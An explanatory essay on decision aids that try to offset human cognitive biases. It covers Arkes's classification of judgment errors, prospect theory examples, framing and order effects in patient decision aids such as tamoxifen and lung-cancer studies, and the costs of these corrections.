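# Debiasing decision aids: tools that allow for human cognitive biases, and what they cost

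## Arkes's argument that decision aids should allow for human bias

A decision aid is a tool that helps a person judge or choose but leaves the decision to them. Examples include a leaflet that describes two treatments for a patient, a savings calculator, a scoring rule for diagnosing a disease and an AI system that gives advice. Since the 1970s psychologists have shown that human judgment errs in predictable directions, and people still make these errors when they use a tool. Some designers therefore add a feature to offset a known error, such as a second description of the same facts or a box where the user must enter an estimate before seeing the advice. These features take time and make the tool more complicated. They sometimes cause errors of their own, and some people respond by not using the tool at all.

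Much of the reasoning behind such designs goes back to a 1991 paper by the psychologist Hal Arkes, "Costs and Benefits of Judgment Errors". Arkes argued that judgment errors are a side effect of mental processes that serve people well. He divided the errors into three kinds with different causes, and argued that a remedy for one kind may do nothing for another. Applied to tools, his argument suggests that designers should find out what causes an error before deciding what to build.

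### The vocabulary

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of human judgment from a stated standard of correct judgment. For example, people read about Linda, a clever 31-year-old who studied philosophy and marched against nuclear weapons. More of them then judge it probable that she is a bank teller active in the women's movement than judge it probable that she is a bank teller. The standard here is the probability calculus, under which two things together can never be more probable than one of them alone. Because every bias is a departure from some standard, *A table of biases*, a handout for a university course on judgment, lists a standard beside each error, such as logic for mistakes in syllogisms and the right answer for anchoring.

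Anchoring is the influence that a number or suggestion seen first has on a later judgment. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some people whether African countries made up more or less than 65 percent of the United Nations' members, and asked others the same question with 10 percent. Then they asked everyone to estimate the actual share. The median estimate was 45 percent among people given the high number and 25 percent among those given the low one.

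Debiasing means changing the person, the task or the tool to reduce a cognitive bias, for example by requiring a forecaster to write down one reason why the forecast might be wrong.

A frame is one of several equivalent descriptions of the same facts. "90 percent of patients survive this operation" and "10 percent of patients die in this operation" are two frames, and people often judge the operation differently depending on which one they read.

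A reference point is the state against which a person judges outcomes as gains or losses. An employee who expected a bonus of 1,000 dollars and receives 500 sees it as a loss, while a colleague who expected nothing sees the same 500 as a gain. Loss aversion means giving a loss more weight than a gain of the same size, as people do when they turn down an even bet to win 120 dollars or lose 100.

### One outcome from two reference points

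Kahneman and Tversky built both ideas into prospect theory, their 1979 account of how people choose under risk. Its core is a value function, which gives the felt worth v of an outcome that lies a distance x from the reference point:

v(x) = x^a, when x is a gain or zero

v(x) = −L(−x)^a, when x is a loss

The exponent a lies between 0 and 1, so each further dollar counts for a little less than the one before. The multiplier L is greater than 1, so losses count for more than equal gains. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman estimated a at 0.88 and L at 2.25 for the typical participant in their experiments.

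Suppose the two employees are each offered a choice between 500 dollars for certain and a coin toss for 1,000 dollars or nothing. One compares the outcomes with having nothing, so 500 dollars is a gain. The other had expected 1,000 dollars, so getting 500 is a loss of 500 and getting nothing is a loss of 1,000.

| Option | Value counted from 0 | Value counted from 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 dollars for certain | +237 | −534 |
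| Coin toss for 1,000 dollars or nothing | +218 | −491 |
| Option with the higher value | the certain 500 | the coin toss |

The same 500 dollars is worth 237 to one employee and −534 to the other. The preference flips too. Counting from zero, the bend in the curve makes the second 500 dollars worth less than the first, so the toss is a poor trade. Counting from 1,000, the same bend makes the second 500 dollars of loss hurt less than the first, so the toss looks like the better way out. (Prospect theory also adjusts probabilities. The adjustment changes the figures for the toss and leaves both preferences as they are.)

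Both employees would end up with the same money. Whoever words the question, or writes the screen it appears on, can decide which column applies.

### Three kinds of error

Arkes argued that a beneficial adaptation can have harmful effects and still be worth keeping. He was partly answering the objection that evolution would have removed the biases psychologists find in the laboratory if they did real harm, so they must be harmless or unreal. Soma and Tsuzuki's (2014) review of debiasing research, *Recent trends in research on decision making with respect to debiasing*, recounts his example of the body's alarm response. A racing heart, sweat and wide pupils help an animal flee or fight, but the same response causes stress disorders when it becomes chronic. Arkes thought the processes behind judgment also persist because they are beneficial on the whole, even though they produce errors.

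Some errors come from strategy, when a person uses an easier method because a better one does not seem worth the effort. Soma and Tsuzuki's example is the lexicographic rule, under which a chooser takes the option that scores highest on the most important attribute and looks at a second attribute only to break a tie. Someone who buys the cheapest laptop without reading anything else on the label is following this rule. It saves time but occasionally leaves the buyer with a terrible laptop. Arkes's remedy is to make the better method more worthwhile, for instance by rewarding accuracy, holding the person accountable for the result, or making the method easier to use.

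Other errors are a side effect of associative memory, which usually brings up the right things but sometimes brings up the wrong ones. Soma and Tsuzuki put anchoring in this category, along with hindsight bias, the tendency after an event to exaggerate how well one could have predicted it. The clearest demonstration is an older experiment of Arkes's own, which Arkes and Kajdasz (2011) describe in *Intuitive Theories of Behavior*. Students of hearing and speech science saw four symptoms of Down's syndrome, and about half of them made the diagnosis. Twelve days later all of them saw twelve symptoms and had to say which they had seen before. Four were old, four were new but typical of the syndrome, and four were new and unrelated to it. The students who had missed the diagnosis had little trouble recognizing all eight new symptoms as new. Those who had got it right hesitated over the four typical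 ones, because the knowledge that had helped them make the diagnosis interfered with their memory of what they had read. They knew that a fissured tongue goes with the syndrome and that this child had the syndrome, so they could not be sure whether they had read about the tongue.

Arkes's remedy for errors of association is to prompt other associations. Arkes and Kajdasz cite the standard evidence, a 1980 experiment by Asher Koriat and colleagues in which participants answered two-option questions and stated how confident they were. The control group was overconfident, as people usually are. A second group first wrote down a reason for the answer they had chosen and was just as overconfident, presumably because people already think of such reasons without being asked. A third group wrote down a reason for the option they had rejected, and their confidence matched their accuracy much better.

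The remaining errors are psychophysically based. Psychophysics studies how the felt strength of a stimulus relates to its physical size, and the relation is seldom a straight line. Gains and losses follow the same pattern, as the value function describes. In Soma and Tsuzuki's example, the difference between 5,000 and 10,000 yen feels large, but the same difference between 100,000 and 105,000 yen feels like almost nothing. The remedy for these errors is to change the frame or the reference point, which moves the outcome to a different place on the value function without changing the function's shape.

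### Sunk cost under three explanations

Psychologists call it the sunk-cost effect when a filmgoer sits through a bad film because the ticket cost money. By economists' standards the money should not count, because it is gone whether the filmgoer stays or leaves. The effect is the best test of whether Arkes's sorting of biases into three categories matters, because Soma and Tsuzuki offer an explanation of it under each one.

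The psychophysical explanation is that further losses hurt less once one has already lost a lot, and the value function makes this exact. Suppose an investor has put 1,000 dollars into a failing venture and still measures gains and losses from before that investment. The investor's position has a value of −982. Losing another 100 dollars lowers it by 86, to −1,068, whereas the same loss would lower a newcomer's value by 129. Now suppose the investor can spend another 500 dollars for a 49 percent chance of getting 1,000 back. The expected return is 490 dollars, so the bet loses slightly on average. Stopping has a value of −982 and continuing has a value of −977, so the investor continues. If the investor measures from today instead, stopping has a value of 0 and continuing has a value of −156. A screen that asks "starting from what you have now, would you pay 500 dollars for this chance?"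 therefore reverses the choice.

Paying more for a good decision would not change the investor's choice. If every amount in the example were ten times larger, the function would multiply every value by the same factor, about 7.6, so the ranking of the options would stay the same. But at a chance of 48 percent, the investor already does better to stop, even counting from the old reference point. With Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, the curve's bend explains only a rather mild reluctance to quit. Something else probably also influences people who pour money into hopeless projects.

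The cause may be memory. On the associative explanation, thoughts that fit the original decision to invest come to mind more easily than thoughts that do not, so the venture's prospects look better than they are. A questionnaire experiment about building an aeroplane provides some evidence of this. Respondents who read that construction was under way put the plane's chance of financial success at 0.41, compared with 0.34 for those who read that it had not begun. The new frame is of limited use to an investor like this, who will answer the question about today with an inflated estimate of the chance and may well say yes. Incentives should do no better, because a reward makes people search the same memory harder. Ruscio (1998), in a commentary that takes up Arkes's scheme, argues more generally that prompting people to consider alternative scenarios may reduce errors of association, while rewarding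 better judgment may have no effect on them. Arkes and Kajdasz mention 198 physicians who estimated three measures of a patient's heart function before inserting a catheter that would show the true values. The physicians were conscientious and had a patient in front of them, but their confidence in an estimate had essentially no relation to its accuracy. Asking the investor for reasons why the venture could fail might help.

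The strategic explanation is that the investor follows a bookkeeping rule that keeps past costs in the current account. The rule is easy to apply because it doesn't require a fresh forecast of what each option will bring. Listing reasons for failure doesn't change this rule, since an investor can agree that the chance of success is only 49 percent and still feel bound to earn back the first 1,000 dollars. A reward that depends only on future returns has a fair chance of working because it makes the forecast worth the effort. A tool that makes the forecast for the investor also has a fair chance.

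A designer who has noticed only that users keep putting money into failing projects does not yet know what to build. A question that starts from today, a prompt for contrary reasons and an automatic forecast each address a different cause, and would not work well if the designer had guessed the cause wrong. Several causes may also operate in the same person, in which case the tool needs more than one correction and gets longer.

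The behavior may not be an error at all. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* argues that many apparent sunk cost fallacies in humans and animals are not fallacies, and that a bias toward finishing things may help individuals learn. In *Adaptive rationality*, Haselton et al. (2009) take an evolutionary view and sort the evidence of biases into heuristics, artifacts of the experiments, and error management effects (a bias toward whichever mistake is less harmful). Arkes also starts from the usefulness of the process, but he classifies only errors, all of which call for a remedy. An experimental artifact needs no remedy, and a bias toward the less harmful mistake may be worth keeping.

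Even the lexicographic rule, the usual example of a lazy strategy, has a good defense. It has the same form as the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's rule "Take the Best", in which people go through the cues in order of importance and choose based on the first one that distinguishes the options. Arkes and Kajdasz report that on tasks such as predicting a school's dropout rate, Take the Best does about as well as multiple regression, a statistical method that weighs many cues, and sometimes better. This is partly because a regression fits too closely to the old cases it was built on. A tool that made people consider every attribute could require more effort without making them more accurate. Arkes later came to doubt one of the field's usual standards, that a person's judgments should be consistent with one another. Designers should therefore state which standard they are using before they call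 a judgment biased.

### From errors to tools

Arkes's 1991 paper was about errors and how to reduce them. He argued that biases are by-products of useful processes, so nobody can remove the error and keep everything else. A remedy has to work around the process by changing the payoff, the prompt or the reference point. If telling people about a bias does little, they will not supply the prompt or the new frame themselves when they choose, so something else has to. A decision aid can do this because people use it at that moment and its designer writes the questions. Extending the argument to decision aids goes beyond what Arkes was arguing. So does the claim that the correction has drawbacks, though it draws on his account of how people weigh a strategy's effort against its benefits.

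The argument depends heavily on its supposition about warnings. In 1982 Baruch Fischhoff, a psychologist who had long worked on the question, reviewed attempts to reduce bias. Researchers had tried warning people that a bias might occur, telling them its direction, giving them some feedback, and putting them through long training with coaching. Only the long training achieved much. Soma and Tsuzuki add that in work on overconfidence, intensive personal feedback briefly improved judgment.

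A model that Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke proposed in 1994 suggests why a warning is not enough. To escape a bias, a person must notice the unwanted process, want to correct it, know its direction and size, and be able to adjust. A warning meets the first condition, but a person who has just seen the figure of 65 percent and understands anchoring still doesn't know how far to lower their estimate. Nobody had tested the model as a whole when Soma and Tsuzuki wrote, so it is more a plausible explanation than a finding. Arkes and Kajdasz also hold that awareness of a bias is not enough to avoid it. They conclude that people may need education or training, but do not say that people need better tools.

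Training may also work better than the early reviews implied. In the experiments reported in *Debiasing Decisions*, people watched an instructional video or played a computer game in a single session, and were tested for several biases, including anchoring, before and after. The games, which gave personal feedback and practice, reduced bias by at least 32 percent immediately and at least 24 percent two months later. The videos reduced it by at least 19 percent at both times. The gains carried over to kinds of problem that the sessions had not covered. These results weaken the claim that the correction must be built into the decision aid, but they do not refute it, because the smallest effects left most of the bias in place and the designer of a leaflet or website usually has no chance to train its users.

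Fischhoff had applied the point to tools well before Arkes's paper appeared. In the early 1980s the US National Research Council published a report on research needs in human factors, the study of how equipment should fit its users. Fischhoff was the principal author of its chapter *Human Decision Making*, which says, "Decision aids must accommodate these biases". He reasoned that users usually decide whether to trust a tool's recommendation by whether it feels right. If the intuition behind that feeling is biased, they will accept the tool when it confirms their error and reject it when it corrects them.

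The aids Fischhoff had in mind were computer programs for decision analysis. Such a program prompts the user for the possible actions, the likelihood of their consequences and how much each consequence matters, combines the answers into a recommendation, and repeats the process until the user is satisfied. Each input is a human judgment, so biases enter at the start. Fischhoff noticed that most programs habitually phrase their questions about preferences in one way. Since equivalent frames can elicit inconsistent preferences from the same person, a program that always uses one frame may bias its results without its designers intending it. As the two columns of the bonus example show, a program that had every employee rate shortfalls from an expected bonus would keep eliciting a preference for gambling that a differently worded program would not.

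He also suggested remedies, which fit fairly well under Arkes's later headings. People may give too little weight to distant consequences because they find them hard to picture, so a program might prompt other associations by offering scenarios that make the future concrete. A program can also quickly show the choices that would follow from different sets of priorities, so that users see what their stated values commit them to without a laborious check.

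The same chapter shows the drawback. Fischhoff gives the example of a formal method that requires a patient to say how large an increase in the chance of being alive in five years would exactly make up for a 20 percent chance of not recovering from surgery. The format suits the theory or the programmer, but hardly anyone thinks in such terms. People will answer anyway, since survey researchers have found that respondents give opinions even on subjects that do not exist.

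Asking people to think of alternatives is the best-supported remedy for errors of association, but asking for too many can also increase bias. Soma and Tsuzuki describe experiments in which people who came up with about ten thoughts on how an event could have turned out otherwise showed more hindsight bias than people who came up with about three. Another team found the same pattern with eight alternatives against two, for the bias that comes from having explained an outcome. This is probably because people judge by how easily thoughts come to mind. The tenth alternative is hard to find, and that difficulty makes the actual outcome seem inevitable. A decision aid that gives users ten empty boxes for alternatives may therefore leave them more biased than one that gives them none.

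People may also refuse to use the aid. Soma and Tsuzuki, following the decision researcher Richard Larrick, write that people dislike hearing that their decisions are wrong, do not want to give up control of how they decide, trust their own judgment too much and find the techniques strange. In *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*, Sieck and Arkes (2005) gave people an equation that classified 77 percent of cases correctly, and traced their reluctance to use it partly to overconfidence. This is a problem for the whole program, because one of the biases that an aid ought to correct also makes people less willing to use it.

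Other researchers have classified debiasing methods differently. In a 1982 review, Fischhoff asked whether the fault lay in the person or the task, and Soll, Milkman and Payne (2016) build on that split. In their scheme, one can either equip the decision maker with knowledge, rules of thumb and formal aids, or change the situation in which the decision is made. Larrick (2004), in *Debiasing*, keeps Arkes's three causes and sorts the remedies into motivational ones such as pay and accountability, cognitive ones such as considering the opposite, and technological ones, which include decision aids. He finds that incentives help little unless people already have the mental skills the task requires. This fits Arkes's view that incentives suit errors of strategy, since a reward can encourage people to use a better method only if they already know it. In 2014, Soma and Tsuzuki found few studies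 showing that decision tools reduce bias, and called for more. Arkes's argument gives a reason to expect a well-matched correction to work, but only testing a given tool can show whether its correction does.

A rival school of researchers, who study how experienced people decide in real settings, questions whether a tool should push against its user and starts from the way people already work. In Klein et al. (1993), *Decision Making in Action*, Marvin Cohen proposes that aids should support better versions of the strategies users prefer. Such an aid for the laptop buyer would keep price first and warn the buyer only when saving a few dollars meant giving up something large. The buyer is more likely to accept this aid because it requires little of them. The approach seems best suited to errors of strategy, where there is a method to improve. It offers less to the investor who counts from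 the wrong starting point, because the investor did not choose that starting point as a method and may not be aware of it.

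## Patient decision aids: showing both frames and checking for order effects

A patient reading a leaflet about an operation is in much the same position as the investor. Someone else wrote down the figures, and the wording they chose sets the point from which the patient will count gains and losses. Medical researchers have tried several ways to address this and have tested some of them in randomized trials.

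A patient decision aid is a leaflet, video or website for someone choosing between treatments or deciding whether to have a screening test. At the least, it states the decision, gives the evidence on the benefits and harms of each option, and helps patients work out which matter most to them. This is roughly the definition in *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), the latest review of trials of such aids by Cochrane, an organization that compiles medical evidence. To help patients work out what matters most, aids often include an exercise in which they rate possible outcomes or choose between options that differ in only one respect.

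Designers build these aids mainly for decisions with no single best answer. Shaffer and Hulsey (2009), in *Are patient decision aids effective?*, give the example of hormone therapy at menopause, which relieves symptoms and protects the bones but raises the risk of breast cancer, heart disease and stroke. A woman who dreads a broken hip and a woman who dreads cancer may sensibly choose differently, so a researcher can't call either choice wrong just by looking at it. The usual standard is that a choice should fit the patient's own values, so it should not change when only the wording does. Researchers can detect this kind of bias only by giving groups the same facts in different words and comparing their choices.

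### The lung-cancer experiment

McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, asked 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine having lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Some people die during or soon after surgery and nobody dies during radiation, but surgery gives a better chance of being alive years later. In one version of the question, 90 of 100 people live through surgery and recovery, and all 100 live through radiation. In another, 10 of 100 die during surgery or recovery, and none die during radiation.

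*Debiasing the Framing Effect in Younger and Older Adults' Medical Decision Making* (Woodhead, 2006) reports that 25 percent chose radiation after the survival wording and 42 percent after the mortality wording. Medical training did not prevent the effect. *Puzzle surgery or radiation*, a short teaching page, reports that 84 percent of physicians chose surgery when they read that 90 percent of patients survived the first month, but only 50 percent did when they read that 10 percent died. The value function helps explain the difference. With Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, going from 100 survivors to 90 lowers felt value by about 5 units, while going from no deaths to 10 lowers it by about 17.

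McNeil and colleagues found that surgery looked better when the figures gave average life expectancy than when they gave the chances of being alive at various times. It also looked better when respondents knew which treatment was which. Both effects appeared among patients, students and physicians. The designer of an aid that fixes the survival wording can therefore still sway the reader in at least two other ways.

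Laboratory studies have replicated the wording effect, though its size varies. In *Five Different Types of Framing Effects in Medical Situation*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2013) asked male undergraduates to rate their preference in a similar cancer problem from 1 (surely radiation) to 6 (surely surgery). The average rating was 3.22 after survival wording and 2.68 after mortality wording, a fairly modest difference of 0.42 standard deviations.

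Evidence from real patients is less clear. Siminoff and Fetting, in *Effects of outcome framing on treatment decisions in the real world*, followed 100 decisions about further treatment for breast cancer and found no significant link between how the doctor framed the outcomes and what the patient chose. But the doctors tended to frame the outcomes in similar ways, so there was little variation in framing to compare. If every doctor in a clinic talks about survival, that framing may influence all the patients in the same way without any study of that clinic detecting it.

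McNeil's team thought that making physicians and patients aware of these effects could reduce the bias. However, warnings have a poor record, and a newly diagnosed patient is unlikely to convert every survival rate into a death rate unprompted. A decision aid can show both rates.

### Showing both frames

Someone who reads both "90 of 100 survive" and "10 of 100 die" might see that the statements are equivalent and judge the fact behind them, which would cancel the bias. They might instead be swayed by both frames and end up in between. Or they might pay attention to one and skim the other. Choices alone can't distinguish canceling from averaging, because both put the group between the groups that saw only one frame, and no neutral wording can show what people would have chosen without a frame. Following one frame is easier to detect, because the group shown both then chooses like one of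 the single-frame groups.

The most direct test, *Effect of Framing as Gain versus Loss on Understanding* (Armstrong, Schwartz and colleagues, 2002), used graphs. The researchers randomly assigned 451 people waiting for jury duty at the Philadelphia courthouse to see survival curves, mortality curves or both. A survival curve falls from 100 percent as people die, while a mortality curve rises from zero. After a practice exercise, participants read single points off the curves, compared two curves, and said whether they would have preventive surgery in three scenarios that differed in how much the surgery helped.

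People who saw only mortality curves answered questions about the graphs less accurately than people who saw survival curves or both kinds. Adding survival curves therefore helped understanding, at least for people who would otherwise have seen only mortality curves. Participants who saw both seem to have taken their answers from the survival curve because it was easier to read. If so, showing both frames improved accuracy but did not make the page neutral, because these participants were still looking at the treatment from the hopeful side.

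I.M. Matters' *Risk framing alters perception of benefit* (2011) reports similar results on understanding among doctors and patients. Participants saw the least benefit in a treatment when they read absolute survival rates, and the most when they read the relative reduction in mortality. A relative reduction is a fraction of the original risk, so a drug that cuts heart attacks from 4 in 100 people to 3 in 100 lowers the risk by 25 percent in relative terms and by 1 in 100 in absolute terms. Participants judged most accurately when they had absolute mortality, absolute survival and the relative reduction together. The framing affected doctors as much as patients.

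The best evidence for the effect on choice comes from a 1999 experiment by Bernstein, Chapman and Elstein, which Woodhead describes. Participants imagined having a chronic disease that would kill them in about two years without treatment. A drug would let them live for about 20 years, but they had to take one of two supplementary drugs with it, each of which caused a disease that shortened life. One group read about the supplementary drugs separately and had to combine the effects themselves. Another read the final life span, and the two groups chose differently. The effect of the wording was smaller in a third group, which read both versions before choosing.

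It didn't vanish in every such study. In a 2001 study by McKee, also in Woodhead's review, the same people received both the survival and the mortality versions of the lung-cancer problem, and some still chose differently between them when the figures gave life expectancy. A physician's recommendation did not remove the effect. Two frames, then, usually reduce the bias and improve understanding. I would not count on them to cancel it, and for graphs the likeliest result is that people rely on the one they find easier. [An editor who must choose only one frame has a better reason to choose survival curves than tradition, since people read them more accurately.]

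Some formats bias choices in ways that adding a second frame can't easily correct. *Making the "Right" Health Care Decisions* (2009), an editorial in *PLoS Medicine*, describes a trial by Cheryl Carling and colleagues in which 2,978 people read one of six presentations of how far statins lower the risk of heart disease. People who read the relative reduction were more likely to choose the drug, however much they had said beforehand that heart disease mattered to them. Under every format, people who cared less about heart disease were less likely to choose statins. Carling's team recommended plain counts, such as 3 in 100, which participants found easiest to understand.

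### Asking for pros and cons

A designer can ask patients to list each treatment's advantages and disadvantages before choosing, instead of adding a frame. In *Framing effect debiasing in medical decision making* (Almashat, Ayotte and colleagues, 2008), 102 undergraduates read three medical vignettes. Some made these lists before they chose, and a control group did not. The control group showed the framing effect in two of the vignettes, and the group that made lists showed it in neither.

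Woodhead, working in the same laboratory, had already tried the method on 63 students and 61 older adults with an average age of 77. Everyone read three versions of the lung-cancer problem. One gave the number of people alive or dead by certain times, another the number who survived or died within each interval, and the third life expectancy. The control group filled in questionnaires on stress, dental care and fitness, which took similar effort. The table shows the effect of wording, measured as the percentage choosing surgery after survival wording minus the percentage choosing it after mortality wording.

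| Group and format | Control | Listed pros and cons |
|---|---|---|
| Students, totals by a given time | 37.5 | 22.0 |
| Students, numbers in each interval | 37.5 | 16.7 |
| Students, life expectancy | 6.2 | 17.5 |
| Older adults, totals by a given time | −0.5 | 44.7 |
| Older adults, numbers in each interval | 42.8 | 40.1 |
| Older adults, life expectancy | 23.3 | 17.1 |

Woodhead counts the students as a success because none of their gaps in the right-hand column is statistically significant. But each gap compares two groups of about 15 people, so it is hard to distinguish a gap of 22 points from either zero or the control group's 37.5. It is safer to conclude that the lists probably helped the students somewhat. The same caution applies to Almashat's result, though the groups were slightly larger.

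Among the older adults, the lists made no difference in one format and seem to have created a framing effect in another. Woodhead noticed that these participants often wrote down things they had heard from friends and relatives, such as a neighbor's painful radiation treatment, instead of the facts on the page. This fits Arkes's scheme rather well, since he prescribed such prompts for errors of association, whereas framing is a psychophysical error. Making a list brings to mind whatever the person already associates with surgery or radiation, which may have little to do with the figures. But when Woodhead scored how relevant each participant's reasons were, the scores did not predict who showed the framing effect, which weakens this explanation.

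Writing down the reasons for a choice seems to reduce framing effects more than expecting to explain it later. In a 1997 experiment by Sieck and Yates, students who justified their choice in writing before making it showed no framing effect on a problem about a disease outbreak. Students who only knew they would have to explain their choice afterwards still showed the effect. On a problem about scholarships, neither instruction removed it.

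### Risks first or benefits first

An aid that shows both frames must still put one first, and it must also put either benefits or harms first. Researchers have tested the order of benefits and harms in a complete aid, Guide to Decide, a website for women at high risk of breast cancer who are considering tamoxifen. The drug lowers the risk of breast cancer and fractures, but it raises the risk of cataracts, blood clots, hormonal symptoms and cancer of the womb. *Informed choice about breast cancer prevention* describes a later version of the aid, which is written at about an eighth-grade reading level and gives each woman her own five-year risk and the side-effect rates for her age and race.

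An aid like this has many parts, and a trial that compares the whole aid with usual care can't show which parts had which effects. In *Using fractional factorial designs to untangle the effects of patient decision aids*, Fagerlin, Nair and colleagues (2005) proposed a fractional factorial experiment instead. They varied five features, each with two versions, which makes 32 possible aids. A full factorial experiment would test all 32. A fractional one tests only some of them, for example 16, chosen so that each version of a feature appears equally often with each version of every other feature. Each woman sees one aid but counts in all five comparisons, so a sample of 600 gives about 300 against 300 for every feature. Five separate experiments of that size would need 3,000 women. But because some combinations are missing, researchers can't separate all the possible interactions between features.

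Fagerlin, Smith and colleagues (2006), in *Decision aid design decisions had significant impact on patients' knowledge*, reported early results from 623 women aged 40 to 74, whose average five-year risk of breast cancer was 2.5 percent.

| Feature | Versions | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Risks first or benefits first | With risks last, women worried more about side effects and thought them more common |
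| Type of risk figure | Total risk or additional risk | With total risk, women worried more about side effects and thought them more common |
| Pictographs (rows of small figures) | With or without | With them, women thought side effects more common, rated their own cancer risk higher and were less likely to say they would take the drug |
| Risks of other diseases | With or without | With them, order mattered less and women were less interested in learning more about tamoxifen |
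| Denominator | Per 100 or per 1,000 | None reported |

If 3 women in 100 get cataracts without a drug and 5 in 100 get them with it, the total risk with the drug is 5 in 100 and the additional risk is 2 in 100. Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees only the total may blame the drug for all five cases.

Ubel, Smith and colleagues (2010), in *Testing whether decision aids introduce cognitive biases*, then analyzed the full sample of 663 women. Those who learned about the risks first thought more favorably of tamoxifen than those who learned about the benefits first. Whatever came last seems to have counted for more, perhaps because it was fresher in memory. Neither order is neutral, so the designers could not avoid this effect by choosing between them. Randomizing the order for each visitor would balance the effect across all the women who use the site, but each would still lean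 toward whatever she read last.

Women who also read about competing health risks (their chances of getting other serious diseases, such as colon cancer) did not show the order effect. Ubel and colleagues' result doesn't establish why. One plausible reason is that a figure such as 2.5 in 100 means little alone, so a reader judges it by the impression the last page left. A list of other risks gives her something firmer to compare it with. In Arkes's terms, the list would be a new reference point, though it could equally work by prompting other associations.

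Showing women the other risks also made them less interested in finding out more about tamoxifen. That may be a sensible reaction to learning that breast cancer is one danger among several. Or the comparison may have made the disease look small, replacing the old bias with a new one. The trial has no independent measure of how interested these women ought to have been, so it can't show which explanation is right.

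### The name of the treatment

McNeil's finding about unnamed treatments has a modern counterpart. Cherkasky, Veazie and colleagues (2015), in *Decision Aids*, asked 536 members of internet survey panels to choose between aspirin and a statin to lower the risk of a heart attack. All saw the same figures for the benefit and one major side effect, but only half the aids named the drugs. The team gave some participants a plain balance sheet and had others also complete an exercise judging the differences between the drugs and weighing benefits against risks.

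When the aid left out the names, 56 percent of participants chose the statin, compared with 25 percent when it included them. The extra exercise made no difference. Participants who saw the names did not report different priorities, but they were less likely to see the figures as favoring the statin on either benefits or side effects. A structured exercise does little to correct this, because the judgments it combines are already distorted.

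It isn't obvious that decision aids should omit the treatment names. Patients may know things about aspirin that the table leaves out, such as its price or how they have tolerated it, and they have to learn the name eventually. An aid could show the figures first and the names afterwards, so that patients notice if their opinion changes. Cherkasky's team did not test that sequence.

### Arranging the page by the patient's own priorities

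The aids described so far are meant to weaken the influence of layout. Bansback, Li and colleagues (2014) instead use that influence in their Dynamic Computer Interactive Decision Application, described in *Development and preliminary user testing of the DCIDA*. The program is meant to address four problems: patients have unstable values, are swayed by order, give rare side effects too much weight, and are overwhelmed by too much information.

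DCIDA asks patients what matters to them at the start, whereas most aids ask near the end. The patient moves a set of linked sliders that divide up a pie chart, so giving more weight to pain relief takes weight away from something else. The program then presents the detailed facts in the order of those weights, and the patient rates each option on each point. The summary page lists outcomes from most to least important, in rows that get narrower, so a rare side effect that the patient cares little about takes up little space. Lighter shading marks the better option in each row. The program also preselects the option with the highest total, though the patient can pick another.

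The total is a weighted sum. Suppose a patient with a painful knee gives pain relief a weight of 50, stomach damage 30 and cost 20. An anti-inflammatory drug scores 80, 30 and 50 on these, where a higher score is better, and acetaminophen scores 40, 80 and 70. The anti-inflammatory gets 0.5 × 80 + 0.3 × 30 + 0.2 × 50 = 59, and acetaminophen gets 58. If the patient moves five points from pain relief to stomach damage, the totals become 56.5 and 60, and the program preselects acetaminophen instead.

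Much therefore depends on the sliders, which patients set before reading the detailed facts. Shaffer and Hulsey doubt that such exercises measure anything stable. Decades of research suggest that people often construct their preferences when asked, and that how they are asked influences the answer. People are also bad at predicting how they would feel in poor health. Patients on dialysis, for instance, rate their quality of life higher than healthy people expect. An ill-considered answer affects one page in a conventional aid, but in DCIDA it affects the order, the size of the rows and the default. Patients can go back and change the weights, but this helps only if they notice that something is wrong.

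DCIDA puts the most important outcome at the top on the assumption that people attend most to what comes first, but the women in the tamoxifen trial who used Guide to Decide were swayed by what came last. The assumption may still hold for DCIDA, since its summary shows all the rows at once, while the women read one topic after another.

Bansback's team tested DCIDA on 20 healthy volunteers, who imagined having one of three conditions. They used a conventional aid and then DCIDA, while a camera tracked their eyes. With DCIDA they spent 21 percent more time looking at the feature that mattered most to them, and seven of them changed their preferred option. But because everyone used the conventional aid first, some of the changes may have come from thinking about the decision twice. It is also not known whether the seven volunteers' new choices were better. The team presents the results as preliminary.

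### What the corrections cost

The most predictable drawback is length. Guide to Decide covers seven outcomes, from breast cancer to cataracts. Giving each a figure with and without the drug takes 14 figures, and stating them all in both frames takes 28. Adding a second drug raises that to 42. The designers faced a similar problem after a large trial showed that another drug, raloxifene, prevented invasive breast cancer as well as tamoxifen did, and the aid had to cover both. *Information overload in breast cancer decision making* describes how the researchers then tested a combined pictograph and a summary table to reduce the load on readers.

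The extra figures are hardest on people who are uncomfortable with numbers, who also seem to need the correction most. In *Dissecting the risky-choice framing effect*, Peters and Levin (2008) found that the frame had a large effect on less numerate people's choices, beyond what they thought of each option. Highly numerate people's choices followed almost entirely from how attractive they had rated the options. To benefit from a second frame, less numerate readers must notice that two sets of numbers agree, which is the kind of task they find difficult. Similarly, older participants in Woodhead's study read the interval figures several times and complained that they were hard to follow. Because number tasks are difficult for some people, Bansback's team used sliders and a pie chart instead of the usual exercise of dividing 100 points.

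Decision aids add little time to consultations. The Cochrane review pooled 209 trials with 107,698 participants. In eight trials where patients used an aid during the visit, the consultation lasted 1.5 minutes longer on average. In five small trials where they used it beforehand, there was no difference in length. A doctor who used an aid with 20 patients in a day would spend about half an hour more, and could avoid most of that by giving patients the aid to use at home before the visit.

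Compared with usual care, decision aids raised knowledge scores by about 12 points out of 100, and people who used them were nearly twice as likely to have an accurate idea of the risks. They were also 1.75 times as likely to make an informed choice that matched their values, although the reviewers are less certain of this figure. Regret did not differ. These results are for whole aids, and most of the gain probably comes from giving people information they would not otherwise have had. The studies did not isolate the effect of adding a second frame or a list of competing risks, or measure how many readers give up because of the addition.

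### What the standards ask for

The International Patient Decision Aid Standards, a set of quality criteria drawn up by researchers, require aids to present information and options in a balanced way. Abhyankar, Volk and colleagues (2013) reviewed this requirement for the group behind the standards in *Balancing the presentation of information and options in patient decision aids*, and found that the guidelines hardly explained what balance meant. They proposed that a balanced aid should cover all the relevant options, including doing nothing where that is an option, and all the important aspects of each, giving equal weight to good and bad points. Balance also applies to format, including whether an aid uses positive or negative frames, and absolute or relative risks.

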